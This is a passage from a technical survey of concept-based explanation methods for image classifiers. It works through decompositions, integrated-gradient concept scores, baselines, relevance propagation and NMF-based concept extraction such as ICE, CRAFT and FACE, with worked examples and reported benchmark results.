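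These explanations can expose differences between networks that a single heatmap would hide. VGG16 and ResNet-18 both classified an image of a crosswalk correctly, but "airplane" was among the top contributions for VGG16. Both misclassified a picture of a recreation room with playing cards spread over a table. ResNet-18 classified it as an art school, with "hand", "paper" and "drawing" as the main contributions, while VGG16 classified it as a cafeteria, mainly because of "table", "chair" and "map". People shown such explanations generally rated them as more reasonable than single heatmaps, although an explanation can seem reasonable and still be wrong.

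A large coefficient means that the class weights resemble the concept vector, not that the network recognises the concept first and then infers the class. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network could plausibly work in that order. For ten randomly chosen scene classes, they took the five concepts with the largest coefficients and measured how accurately a linear classifier could learn each concept from a network's features. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3 on their accuracy measure, all five were harder, from "toilet" at 39.9 to "screen door" at 9.6. A network that detects screen doors so poorly is unlikely to rely on them to recognise bathrooms. The concept vector may instead represent something that often appears with screen doors,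 such as tiled walls.

### Networks with more than one layer on top

The exact sum depends on having only a linear layer above the concept vectors. For other networks, Zhou and colleagues borrow the weights of Grad-CAM, a heatmap method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for networks with several layers after the last convolution. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the logit at every position of the convolutional layer and averages it over the positions, which gives one weight per channel:

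*wₖ*(*a*) = average over positions of ∇*hₖ*

Selvaraju and colleagues describe these weights as a partial linearisation of the layers above. If those layers only average and apply a linear formula, the weights match the ordinary class weights up to a constant factor.

Zhou and colleagues replace *wₖ* with the gradient *wₖ*(*a*) and decompose it in the same way. The gradient depends on the input, so each image gets its own concepts and coefficients. One zebra photograph might yield "stripes" and "muzzle", and another "stripes" and "grass". The coefficients no longer describe a fixed rule for the class, and the contributions add up only to a linear approximation of the score.

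### The residual

The residual is often the largest part of the explanation. For ResNet-50 trained to classify scenes, it averaged 65.9% with the dictionary of 660 concepts, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the concepts do not explain most of the network's behaviour. They suggest that the dictionary may lack the right concepts, which more labelling could fix, or that the network may use visual patterns that match no human concept, which no dictionary of human concepts could capture.

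The ban on negative coefficients is another cause. Bai and colleagues give an example in which the importance vector is (1, 1) and the concept vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). An unrestricted fit is perfect:

(1, 1) = −9 × (1, 0) + 10 × (1, 0.1)

The exact fit gives the first concept a negative coefficient, which is strange because a step along either concept vector would raise the output. If negative coefficients are not allowed, the best fit drops the first concept and gives the second a coefficient of about 1.09. The explanation now looks sensible, but the residual is 63% as long as the importance vector, even though the two concepts could have reproduced that vector exactly. A large residual therefore does not prove that concepts are missing.

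Negative weights are useful when a concept is evidence against a class. *ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) fits a linear formula that predicts a network's decisions from labels of what each image contains. In this formula, for instance, visible sky lowers the score for shops and restaurants. *ELUDE* also replaces the residual with a few unnamed directions in activation space. For a network that sorts scenes into 16 groups, 29 labelled attributes reproduced 46.2% of its decisions. Adding eight unnamed directions raised this to over 75%, close to the 78.0% reached with all the features. (The paper quotes the 65.9% of Zhou and colleagues as the share explained, but it is the share left over.) Eight directions are easier to inspect than a residual with hundreds of entries. In a similar fit with four directions, one responded most to castle-like buildings.

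### Which score answers which question?

In the example with "striped" and "zigzag", the separate and joint scores are both correct. The separate score for "zigzag", 0.6, shows that the zebra logit would rise if the picture's activations moved towards those of zigzag patterns, even though "striped" could account for the rise. The joint scores, 1 and 0, divide the importance vector between the two concepts without counting anything twice.

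Joint scores depend on which other concepts are in the set. Without "striped", the coefficient of "zigzag" would rise from 0 to 0.6, although the network hasn't changed. A concept can therefore look important because a better one is missing, or drop out because a near-duplicate took its place. Separate scores don't have this problem, so they are better for testing a single hypothesis, such as whether a skin cancer classifier responds to timestamps.

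The choice between a separate score for each concept and a joint decomposition also depends on how the researcher made the concept vectors. A separate score treats the vector as a direction of movement, so the vector should point the way the activations move when the concept appears, as the pattern CAV is designed to do. A joint decomposition rewrites the class score as a sum of concept detector outputs, so it can work well with vectors made from a concept classifier's weights.

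In the earlier two-unit example, where the weights (1, −1) detect stripes and (0, 1) detect brightness, a joint fit corrects both errors of the separate projection. For the class that depends only on brightness, it gives stripes no weight:

(0, 1) = 0 × (1, −1) + 1 × (0, 1)

For the score that was stripes plus twice the brightness, it recovers the effect of stripes:

(1, 1) = 1 × (1, −1) + 2 × (0, 1)

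This works only if brightness is one of the concepts in the set. If the researcher has not thought of it, "striped" is the only concept left to fit, and both errors return.

An unrestricted joint fit can produce a useless ranking when many concepts overlap. Bai and colleagues scored 112 attributes of birds, such as bill shape and eye colour, for a network that identifies 200 species. They ranked the attributes for each picture and measured what share of the attributes people had assigned to the species appeared in the top 30. Separate scores found 98% of them and joint scores only 31%, while a random ranking would find about 27%. The test measures agreement with people's descriptions, so it does not show that the separate scores more faithfully reflect what the network used. But joint scores that rank a bird's visible features little better than chance would be hard to use. Unlike Interpretable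 Basis Decomposition, the joint fit in this test did not require positive coefficients or a short list of concepts. Both restrictions help to prevent large coefficients from cancelling each other out.

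## How can the score measure contribution and not just sensitivity?

Conceptual sensitivity predicts how the class score would change if a photograph's activations moved slightly further towards "striped". But someone who asks why a network recognised a zebra usually wants to know the concept's contribution, which is how much of the score comes from the stripes already in the photograph. Measuring contribution requires a baseline, meaning a reference input or activation that counts as "no stripes" or "no information".

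### Saturation and integrated gradients

An activation can contribute to the output even where the gradient is 0. Suppose a layer has one unit and the output is *h*(*a*) = min(*a*, 1), which rises with the activation up to 1 and then saturates, or stays flat. For a photograph with *a* = 2, the gradient is 0, so any score based on it is also 0, even though the activation has raised the output from 0 to 1 compared with a baseline of 0. Multiplying the gradient by the activation, another common score, also gives 2 × 0 = 0.

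Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this problem with integrated gradients. Their method adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline *a*′ to the actual activations *a*:

contribution of unit *i* = (*aᵢ* − *a*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ *gᵢ*(*a*′ + α(*a* − *a*′)) dα

Here *gᵢ* is the rate at which the output changes with unit *i*, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. The integral is the average rate along the line. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the average is 0.5 and the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole change in the output.

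With many units, the contributions still add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) points out that this follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since the small changes along a path add up to the total change. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which uses integrated gradients to trace a concept back to pixels, takes 50 to 300 steps.

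*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warns that the answer depends on the baseline. In the example, a baseline of 1 gives a contribution of 0, because the output is already at its maximum there, while a baseline of −1 gives a contribution of 2. All three answers are correct, but each compares the input with a different baseline.

Integration changes the scores more for some networks than for others. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that if a model is smooth enough, any method that satisfies completeness and two other common requirements gives scores close to the gradient multiplied by the input. Integration therefore matters most when the gradient changes sharply between the baseline and the photograph.

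### Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity

Schrouff and colleagues apply integrated gradients to concepts. Their Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS) is the product of two factors:

*ICS* = [(*a* − *a*′) · *v*] × ∫₀¹ ∇*h*(*a*′ + α(*a* − *a*′)) · *v* dα

The first factor is how much further the photograph lies along the concept vector *v* than the baseline does. The second is the average conceptual sensitivity between the baseline and the photograph. In this formula *h* is the predicted probability instead of the logit, so an ICS of 0.3 attributes 30 percentage points of probability to the concept.

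The first factor corrects for positive sensitivity to a concept that the image lacks. For example, the "zebra" output can be positively sensitive to "striped" for an image of a brown horse. If the image's activations lie less far along the "striped" vector than the baseline's, the first factor is negative and the ICS is too, so the lack of stripes correctly counts against "zebra".

However, a positive ICS does not always mean that the concept is present. For a fixed baseline, reversing the concept vector changes the sign of both factors, so their product stays the same. A zebra photograph can therefore get a positive score for "feathers" if feathers would count against "zebra" and the photograph has fewer of them than the baseline. Interpreting the score requires looking at the two factors separately.

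The scores for a set of concepts need not add up to the change in the prediction. Suppose that a photograph differs from the baseline by (1, 0) and the gradient is (1, 0) all along the line, so the output rises by 1. With the earlier vectors for "striped", (1, 0), and "zigzag", (0.6, 0.8), the scores are

- striped: 1 × 1 = 1
- zigzag: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

Together the scores exceed the total because the vectors overlap. The score for "zigzag" alone would be less than the total. The scores add up to the total only if the vectors are at right angles and span the whole space. For example, pairing "zigzag" with the direction (0.8, −0.6) gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, but that direction probably has no name. Even a single score can exceed the total change if other directions have a negative effect, although Schrouff and colleagues rarely saw an ICS above 1.

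### What counts as "no stripes"?

A common baseline is a black image, which the lower part of the network converts into activations. Schrouff and colleagues also consider white images, random noise and the average of many pictures. They found that some of these inputs were far from neutral for the earlier example network, which classifies bars by orientation. The network gave a plain white image a 100% probability of showing a vertical bar and a black one 62%. For random noise, it often gave one orientation or the other a probability near 100%.

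An alternative is to start from the photograph's own activations and remove only the concept. Schrouff and colleagues propose two such baselines:

concept-forgetting: *a*′ = *a* − λ*v*

concept-occluding: *a*′ = *a* − (*v* · *a* + *b*)*v*

The first moves the activations back along the concept vector by a chosen distance λ. The second moves them to the nearest point on the concept classifier's boundary, where it cannot tell striped from plain. (Here *v* has unit length and *b* is the classifier's constant on the same scale.)

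With either baseline, the photograph and the baseline differ only along *v*, so the concept receives credit for the whole change:

*ICS* = *h*(*a*) − *h*(*a*′)

This closed form replaces the integral with two runs of the upper part of the network. It also makes the score easy to explain as the drop in probability caused by subtracting the concept vector.

If λ is fixed, the concept-forgetting baseline subtracts the same amount of "striped" from a zebra and from a brown horse, which has no stripes to lose. Schrouff and colleagues note that a small λ makes every score small, while a large one can make every direction look relevant, and they leave the choice of λ to future work. Subtracting a vector also differs from removing stripes from a scene. Schrouff and colleagues found that a picture could produce activations with the concept reversed but still look the same to a person and receive the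 same prediction.

A second closed form applies to the last layer of a two-class network. The baseline here is the nearest activation at which the network gives both classes a probability of 0.5. If *p* is the photograph's predicted probability and θ is the angle between the concept vector and the class weights, then

*ICS* = cos²θ × (*p* − 0.5)

At an angle of 60 degrees, cos²θ is 0.25, so a photograph with *p* = 0.9 gets a score of 0.1. This score grows with the network's confidence, unlike the plain sensitivity of the logit in this layer. But the factor *p* − 0.5 is the same for every concept, so all photographs with *p* above 0.5 get the same ranking of concepts. The square also amplifies errors in estimating the concept vector. If an error halves the cosine, the score falls to a quarter.

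### Testing the scores with bars and pasted objects

The bar network offers a test with a known answer because it did not rely on colour. When Schrouff and colleagues changed only the colour of the bars, the network's output changed by about 0.001 on average. Colour still had a significant TCAV score in two of the three layers. This score is the fraction of a class's images with positive conceptual sensitivity, however small that sensitivity is. The ICS scores were near zero for colour. For orientation, they were about 50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones.

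Their second test used BAM, a dataset of objects such as dogs and backpacks pasted onto scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. It has ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, combined so that neither predicts the other. One network learned to name the object, with 80% accuracy, and another learned to name the scene, with 91%. "Dog" should therefore matter to the first network and not to the second. Schrouff and colleagues measure this with a contrast score:

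contrast = score where the concept is the target class − highest score for any class in the other network

The evaluation uses only correctly classified images, so that the network's mistakes don't count against the explanation. The ideal contrast for TCAV is 0.5, because a relevant concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one should score 0.5, the level expected by chance. For ICS, a larger contrast is better.

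TCAV was very unstable in the last layer of ResNet-50. When Schrouff and colleagues recomputed the concept vectors from resampled pictures, the 95% interval for TCAV's contrast ran from 0 to 1 for four of six concepts, because irrelevant concepts tended to score either 0 or 1 instead of 0.5. ICS, using the concept-forgetting baseline and λ = 100, had contrasts between 0.73 and 0.92 with narrow intervals.

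The size of these contrasts depended heavily on the baseline, as the medians for the last layer show:

| Concept | Concept-forgetting | Black image | Neutral prediction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Backpack | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Bird | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Dog | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Bamboo forest | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Bedroom | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Bowling alley | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

Every contrast is positive, so ICS distinguishes relevant from irrelevant concepts with all three baselines. But "backpack" scores 15 times as high with the first baseline as with the third, and "bamboo forest" has the highest contrast with the first two baselines but the lowest with the third. A statement such as "the backpack contributed 18%" is therefore meaningless unless the baseline is stated.

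ICS also worked much worse in earlier layers. In the earliest ResNet-50 layer that Schrouff and colleagues tested, the interval for the contrast included zero for five of the six concepts, even with the concept-forgetting baseline. They suspect the concept vectors are the cause, because these layers have many more dimensions than there are example pictures. When they reduced the number of examples per dimension from 30 to 0.1 in the bars test, the contrast fell from 45% to 15%.

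Ordinary photographs have no known correct scores to check against, but the scores looked plausible. In three hand-picked zebra pictures, "striped" scored higher in the close-ups, and "horse" scored higher when the animal was far away. For the class "basketball", the TCAV scores of ball, hoop, floor and jersey were all 1, while ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second.

### Tracing relevance back through one channel

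ICS produces a number but does not show where in the picture the concept had its effect. Other methods add a map, often with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the class score and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its activation:

relevance passed from unit *j* to input *i* = (*zᵢⱼ* / *zⱼ*) × *Rⱼ*

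Here *zᵢⱼ* is the input's activation times its weight, *zⱼ* is the sum of these products over all inputs, and *Rⱼ* is the relevance of unit *j*. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. Ideally the total relevance stays the same in every layer, which researchers call conservation.

In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) pause this process at a chosen layer, set the relevance of every channel but one to zero, then continue back to the pixels. The resulting map shows which parts of the picture affected the class score through that channel. In effect, this projects the relevance onto one axis of activation space, so it requires no concept vector or labelled examples. Because relevance is conserved, the relevances of all the channels in a layer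 add up to the total.

The drawback is that the channels have no names. To help the user interpret a channel, the method shows pictures in which that channel was especially relevant to a prediction, cropped to the relevant parts. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the researchers named the main channels "dots", "red spot" and "black eyes". These names are the researchers' interpretations, and a channel may respond to several unrelated things.

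In a VGG16 network, Achtibat and colleagues found several channels that responded to the white lettering of a watermark across a picture of a safe. They switched off the 20 most relevant channels in the watermark area, one after another, and concluded that the watermark helped the network but was not decisive. One of these channels also responded to watermarks on whistles, mops and screws, which suggests that the network had learned the same shortcut for many classes. But it also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and spider webs, so removing it could harm legitimate predictions.

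Achtibat and colleagues also trained a network to rely on a black border around pictures and compared it with one that did not. They asked participants, 25 for each explanation method, whether the border had affected a prediction. With concept relevance propagation, participants answered correctly in 89% of the cases where it had and 73% of those where it had not, compared with 75% and 53% for Grad-CAM and 54% and 50% for pixel maps from integrated gradients. Guessing would give 50%. Participants nevertheless rated the explanations from concept relevance propagation as the least clear. They also knew which artefact to look for, so the study does not show that they would have discovered it themselves.

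The method remains in use. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies it to a network that reads genetic sequences, again treating each filter as one concept. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) uses it for networks that outline or locate objects.

### Filtering relevance through a concept vector

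In *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) replace the single channel with a concept vector to map a concept that the researcher has chosen. They run LRP back to the chosen layer, project the relevance there onto the vector, and pass only the projected part on to the pixels. The resulting map can show, for example, the wheels that helped the network detect a car. The projection breaks conservation, so the map's total is no longer a share of the class score. Motzkus and colleagues accept this because they regard the projection as a filter that removes everything unrelated to the concept.

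They tested the method on two object detectors and compared ordinary CAVs, pattern CAVs and Net2Vec vectors. They first measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside the outlined concept. Net2Vec usually did best, unsurprisingly, since it learns from such outlines. Pattern CAVs did best for "plant", but in most layers they did worse because their maps often included other parts of the object or the background.

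In another test, Motzkus and colleagues deleted pixels from most to least relevant and recorded how far the detection score fell. All three kinds of vector beat a random order, and pattern CAVs did especially well. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a map that includes the whole car is a poor map of the wheel, but deleting its brightest pixels lowers the car's detection score more. The deletion test therefore cannot show which vector best represents "wheel".

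The maps also showed that a concept vector can be narrow. When Motzkus and colleagues sorted pictures by the share of relevance along "wheel", neighbouring pictures had wheels of similar size and orientation, on similar vehicles. The vectors seemed to represent particular views of a wheel more than wheels in general. The method still exposed some suspicious associations, with surfboards, skis and stop signs all contributing to detections of a person.

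### Combining a concept map with a contribution

*Visual-TCAV* goes back to integrated gradients and adds a map of where the concept appears. Its calculation has three parts:

- Integrated gradients give the contribution of every activation to the class logit, starting from a baseline in which all the activations in the layer are zero.
- A difference-of-means CAV, averaged over positions, gives each channel a weight between 0 and 1 for how closely it is associated with the concept.
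- A concept map gives each position a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly the concept appears there.

The method multiplies the three and adds up the results. The user sees the concept map and one number for each class and layer. When a network mistook a photograph of an ox for a dalmatian, the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score.

*Visual-TCAV* discards negative contributions and rescales the rest so that they total 1 for the class whose logit rose most above the baseline. An uncertain prediction can therefore have the same total as a confident one, and the method cannot show evidence against a class. *CE-FAM* estimates contributions by masking channels and recording the fall in the class score, and it keeps negative values. It found, for example, that "yellow" counted strongly against "indigo bunting", a blue bird.

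To check its scores, *Visual-TCAV* trained five networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. The share of training pictures with a small letter tag matching the class varied between networks, from 0% to 100%. The networks were then tested on pictures that had the wrong tags. If accuracy fell sharply, the network had relied on the tag more than on the object. The concept scores matched the networks' reliance on tags and objects well, while TCAV scores were high for both in most networks trained with tags.

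The scores also showed that the networks had largely made little use of the "Z" tag on zebras. The network, when trained only on tagged pictures, classified anything without a "C" or "T" as a zebra, and *Visual-TCAV* correctly gave the "Z" a score close to zero. However, it could not directly show the actual reason for the classification, which was the absence of the other two tags.

ConEx, by Elisha and colleagues, finds its concepts automatically. A language model suggests attributes for each class, and a segmentation model outlines them in pictures. For each concept, ConEx makes a map similar to that of *Visual-TCAV* and multiplies it by LRP relevance, weighted towards the channels associated with the concept. It then blanks out the area where the concept appears and measures the relative drop in the class probability:

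weight = (*p* − *p* without the area) / *p*

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the weight is 0.25. The user sees a map for each concept and a combined map that uses these weights. However, blanking out an area removes everything in it. Blanking out a zebra's stripes also removes its flank, so the weight partly brings back the ambiguity of pixel-based explanations.

In tests that gradually reveal or delete the most important pixels, ConEx did slightly better than eight pixel-based methods. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it scored 59.1 for revealing pixels (higher is better) and 8.5 for deleting them (lower is better). The next best scores were 58.0 and 9.5. The deletion test favours ConEx somewhat, because its weights come from deleting parts of the picture. ConEx also came first on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, with a correctness score of 0.64 against 0.61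 for the runner-up. These tests evaluate the combined map, so they do not show that each concept's contribution is accurate.

### How much depends on the baseline or the rule?

*Visual-TCAV* always uses zero activations as its baseline. In a layer that follows a ReLU, these mean that no filter has detected anything, but real photographs may never produce them. *Why Fake?* (2026), which explains detectors of faked images, instead uses an artificial activation at which its concept detectors are exactly at their decision thresholds. Each concept's contribution is therefore measured relative to uncertainty about its presence rather than to its absence. This extends the concept-occluding baseline to many concepts at once.

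LRP has no explicit baseline, but its propagation rule plays a similar role. According to *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021), the basic rule is equivalent to multiplying the input by the gradient in a ReLU network. It in effect compares each activation with zero, so it can give a saturated feature no relevance. Researchers often use modified rules, and the choice can change the map considerably. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026) compared two rules on a picture of a ship. One highlighted broad areas of the ship, while the other highlighted small patches with both positive and negative relevance. The network was hyperbolic, so the effect may be smaller in an ordinary CNN.

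Concept relevance propagation and the method of Motzkus and colleagues both inherit this dependence. Motzkus and colleagues had to adapt rules designed for classifiers because object detectors had no established practice. Their maps also changed markedly with the choice of concept vector and layer, and that choice matters as much to the user as the choice of rule.

ConEx depends on both an attribution rule and a baseline that fills the blanked-out area, but its performance was fairly stable when either changed. Replacing LRP with three other attribution methods lowered the score for revealing pixels from 59.2 to between 57.0 and 59.0. Filling the area with noise, blur or patches of other pictures changed the gaps between ConEx and competing methods by less than 2%. However, a combined map can perform equally well while credit shifts between concepts, and Elisha and colleagues do not report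 how much the individual weights changed.

The BAM results are the clearest evidence that the choice of baseline can affect individual concepts. Schrouff and colleagues suggest combining several baselines, such as a black and a white image, but they did not test this. Until someone does, it is safer to compute contributions with more than one baseline and to rely on a difference between concepts only if it appears with every baseline.

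## Can a set of concepts account for the whole prediction?

Labelled concepts can leave much of a prediction unexplained, as the large residuals of Interpretable Basis Decomposition show. An alternative is to find concepts in the network's own activations and check whether they are enough to reproduce the prediction. People name these concepts afterwards, if they can.

### ACE: segment, cluster, rank

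*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced automated concept-based explanation (ACE), the best-known method of this kind. ACE needs only a trained network and about 50 photographs of a class.

ACE cuts every photograph into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the pieces range from whole objects to patches of texture. It pads each piece with grey to the network's input size and records the activations. K-means clustering then sorts the pieces into 25 groups with similar activations. ACE keeps the 40 pieces closest to the centre of each group and drops groups that come from only a few photographs. Finally, it uses each remaining group as the example pictures for a concept and ranks the concepts by TCAV score.

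Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes. For police vans, the tyres and the police logo ranked high, while the asphalt did not matter. For basketball, the players' jerseys ranked above the ball, probably because 48 of the 50 training photographs they inspected contained a jersey. (The contribution scores of Schrouff and colleagues, by contrast, put the ball first.)

The concept rankings were tested with two measures. The smallest sufficient concepts are the smallest set from which the network can still predict the class. The smallest destroying concepts are the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong. On 1,000 new images, the network reached about 80% of its original accuracy using only the top five concepts. With those five removed, it misclassified more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

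Both tests add or remove pieces of the image, so a concept gets credit for the effect of everything else in the same area, as it does with the weights in ConEx. The arrangement of the pieces often mattered surprisingly little. When Ghorbani and colleagues scattered examples of a class's top four concepts over a blank image, the network recognised more than 80% of the collages for 20 of the classes.

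People could see that the pieces in a group belonged together. Thirty participants picked out an intruder in 99% of cases, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less on what the groups were, with an average of 56% describing a group with its most common word or a synonym. ACE also sometimes returned near-duplicates, such as wavy, calm and shiny sea.

ACE assigns each image piece to a single concept and discards many pieces, so there is no good way to reconstruct the prediction from the concepts and measure how much is missing.

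### Writing activations as a sum of concepts

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, designed a method, ICE, that can make this return journey. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates every activation *a* as a sum of a few shared concept vectors:

*a* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *uₖvₖ*

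The vectors *v* are the same for all photographs of the class, while the amounts *u* vary by photograph and position. NMF finds both by minimising the squared error, with the constraint that neither contains negative numbers. This suits activations that follow a ReLU, which are never negative. Since one concept cannot cancel another, the vectors tend to represent parts that add up to the whole, such as eyes and a muzzle.

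ICE usually works on the last convolutional layer, where the class score is a linear function of the averaged activations. Suppose that a photograph's averaged activation is (4, 2) and that the concept vectors are (1, 0) and (0.5, 1). The amounts are then 3 and 2:

(4, 2) = 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.5, 1)

If the class weights are (1, −0.5), each concept's weight is the dot product of its vector with them:

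- first concept: (1, 0) · (1, −0.5) = 1
- second concept: (0.5, 1) · (1, −0.5) = 0

Multiplying each concept's amount by its weight gives contributions of 3 × 1 = 3 and 2 × 0 = 0. They add up to 3, which equals the class score without the constant, 4 × 1 − 2 × 0.5. The second concept is present in the photograph but has no effect on this class's score.

The weight is again a projection of the feature importance vector onto a concept vector. Doubling the length of a concept vector would double its weight and halve its amount, so comparing concepts by their contributions is safer. The amounts at each position also map where the concept appears. As in Interpretable Basis Decomposition, the weights describe the class and the contributions explain one prediction, but ICE breaks up the activations instead of the class weights.

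ICE can also find the vectors in other ways. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that the methods all solve the same problem under different restrictions. K-means, as in ACE, allows only one concept per activation. Principal component analysis (PCA) allows negative amounts but requires the vectors to be at right angles. It gives the smallest possible error, but its vectors can change a lot with a different sample of pictures.

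The table combines their measurements for ResNet-50 with the results of Zhang and colleagues' test of whether people could recognise the concepts. Each participant saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose which of five sets of examples matched it.

| Method | Reconstruction error (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) | Correct matches (chance is 20%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
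| PCA | 0.54 | 0.38 | 37.8% |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.08 | 66.3% |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.14 | 74.4% |

NMF is a good compromise, but its advantage over k-means in the matching task is uncertain. The study had 157 participants and covered three combinations of network and dataset. NMF significantly outperformed PCA in all three, but k-means in only one. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the ResNet-50 group shown in the table, those who saw PCA concepts were usually wrong but reported 78% confidence, about the same as the others.

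Zhang and colleagues also measured fidelity, meaning how closely predictions from the reconstructed activations match the original model's. PCA did best, NMF came close and k-means was worst. With 30 or more concepts, classifying images from the PCA or NMF reconstruction would have reduced accuracy by 2–5%.

### CRAFT: importance from random changes

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues apply NMF to random crops of photographs and average each crop's activations over all positions. They choose the photographs by the network's prediction instead of the true label, so the concepts can also explain mistakes. For example, a ResNet-50 classified a picture of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants, which often appear in photographs of people shovelling.

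One objection to ICE is that it would treat grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This seems overstated, since ICE uses the same concept vectors at every position.

If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts. In an intruder test, using sub-concepts raised laypeople's accuracy from 61% to 67%. A similar gain among machine learning experts was not statistically significant.

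To measure a concept's importance for a class, CRAFT multiplies every amount by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the output. It repeats this many times and calculates the total Sobol index:

*Sᵢ* = average variance of the output when only concept *i* varies / total variance of the output

For one photograph and a linear class score, the index depends only on the contributions *c*. The score is then the sum of the terms *mᵢcᵢ*, where *mᵢ* is the random number, and each term has a variance of *cᵢ*²/12. The index is therefore

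*Sᵢ* = *cᵢ*² / (*c*₁² + … + *cₖ*²)

In the example above, the concepts have Sobol indices of 1 and 0. Contributions of 3 and 1 would give 0.9 and 0.1, and so would 3 and −1, so the index cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. It is more useful in non-linear layers, where it includes interactions between concepts. If the output were the product of the two random numbers, each concept would score 4/7. These scores add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction.

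Fel, Picard and colleagues compared this ranking with the TCAV ranking on more than 100,000 images. Removing concepts in Sobol order lowered the class score faster, and adding them in that order raised it faster.

CRAFT also draws a heatmap for each concept. This requires the gradient of the concept's amount with respect to the pixels, but CRAFT finds the amount by optimisation rather than from a formula. It therefore differentiates the conditions that the best solution must satisfy, which is called implicit differentiation. In the two-concept example, when both amounts are positive, *u*₁ = *a*₁ − 0.5*a*₂ and *u*₂ = *a*₂. Raising the second activation by 0.1 raises the second amount by 0.1 and lowers the first by 0.05. Ordinary backpropagation then carries these rates of change back to the pixels.

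In the main human test, participants studied a network's predictions with explanations and then predicted its answers for new pictures. A score of 1 means they did as well as people who had seen no explanations. For telling wolves from huskies, where the network was biased, CRAFT scored 1.53, against 1.34 for Grad-CAM and 1.15 for ACE. For classifying leaves, CRAFT scored 1.15 and the best heatmaps scored 1.13. For telling apart two species of fox, no method scored above 1, and CRAFT scored 0.87.

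The factorisation is still in use. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) follows CRAFT to find concepts, then trains a new classifier on a graph whose nodes are these concepts.

### FACE: preserving the predictions too

NMF is fitted to reproduce the activations, without giving priority to the parts that affect the prediction. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took photographs that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced the activations with CRAFT's NMF reconstructions. For the class "train", only 40% of the predictions were still correct.

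Their method, FACE, adds a second term to what NMF minimises:

½ × squared reconstruction error + λ × KL(original prediction ‖ reconstructed prediction)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and λ sets the weight of this term. With FACE, every prediction in the same test stayed correct. Across ten ImageNet classes, the divergence on ResNet-34 was 0.22 for FACE, 0.24 for CRAFT and 0.36 for ICE. The gap was wider on MobileNetV2, a smaller network, with 0.22 for FACE, 0.40 for CRAFT and 0.47 for ICE.

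FACE was designed to minimise this divergence, so a better test is whether removing its top concepts lowers the network's accuracy faster than removing those of other methods. For ResNet-34 it did, with a deletion score of 0.89, compared with 0.75 for CRAFT and 0.48 for ICE (higher is better). FACE's top concept for "gray hair" showed facial features, whereas CRAFT's showed hair. Bhusal and colleagues found that a very large λ made the explanations worse on ImageNet, and they did not test whether people understand FACE's concepts.

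### What a small reconstruction error guarantees

Bhusal and colleagues argue that a small reconstruction error offers no control over the predictions. A theorem by Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, shows that this is too strong:

fidelity error ≤ *L* × reconstruction error

Both errors are root mean squares over a set of images. The theorem requires the prediction head, the part of the network above the chosen layer, to be Lipschitz, meaning that moving the activations by some distance changes the output by at most *L* times that distance. For a single linear class score, *L* is the length of that class's weight vector.

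The argument for "no control" assumes the weights can be arbitrarily large, but any given network has fixed weights. The guarantee can still be too loose to be useful.

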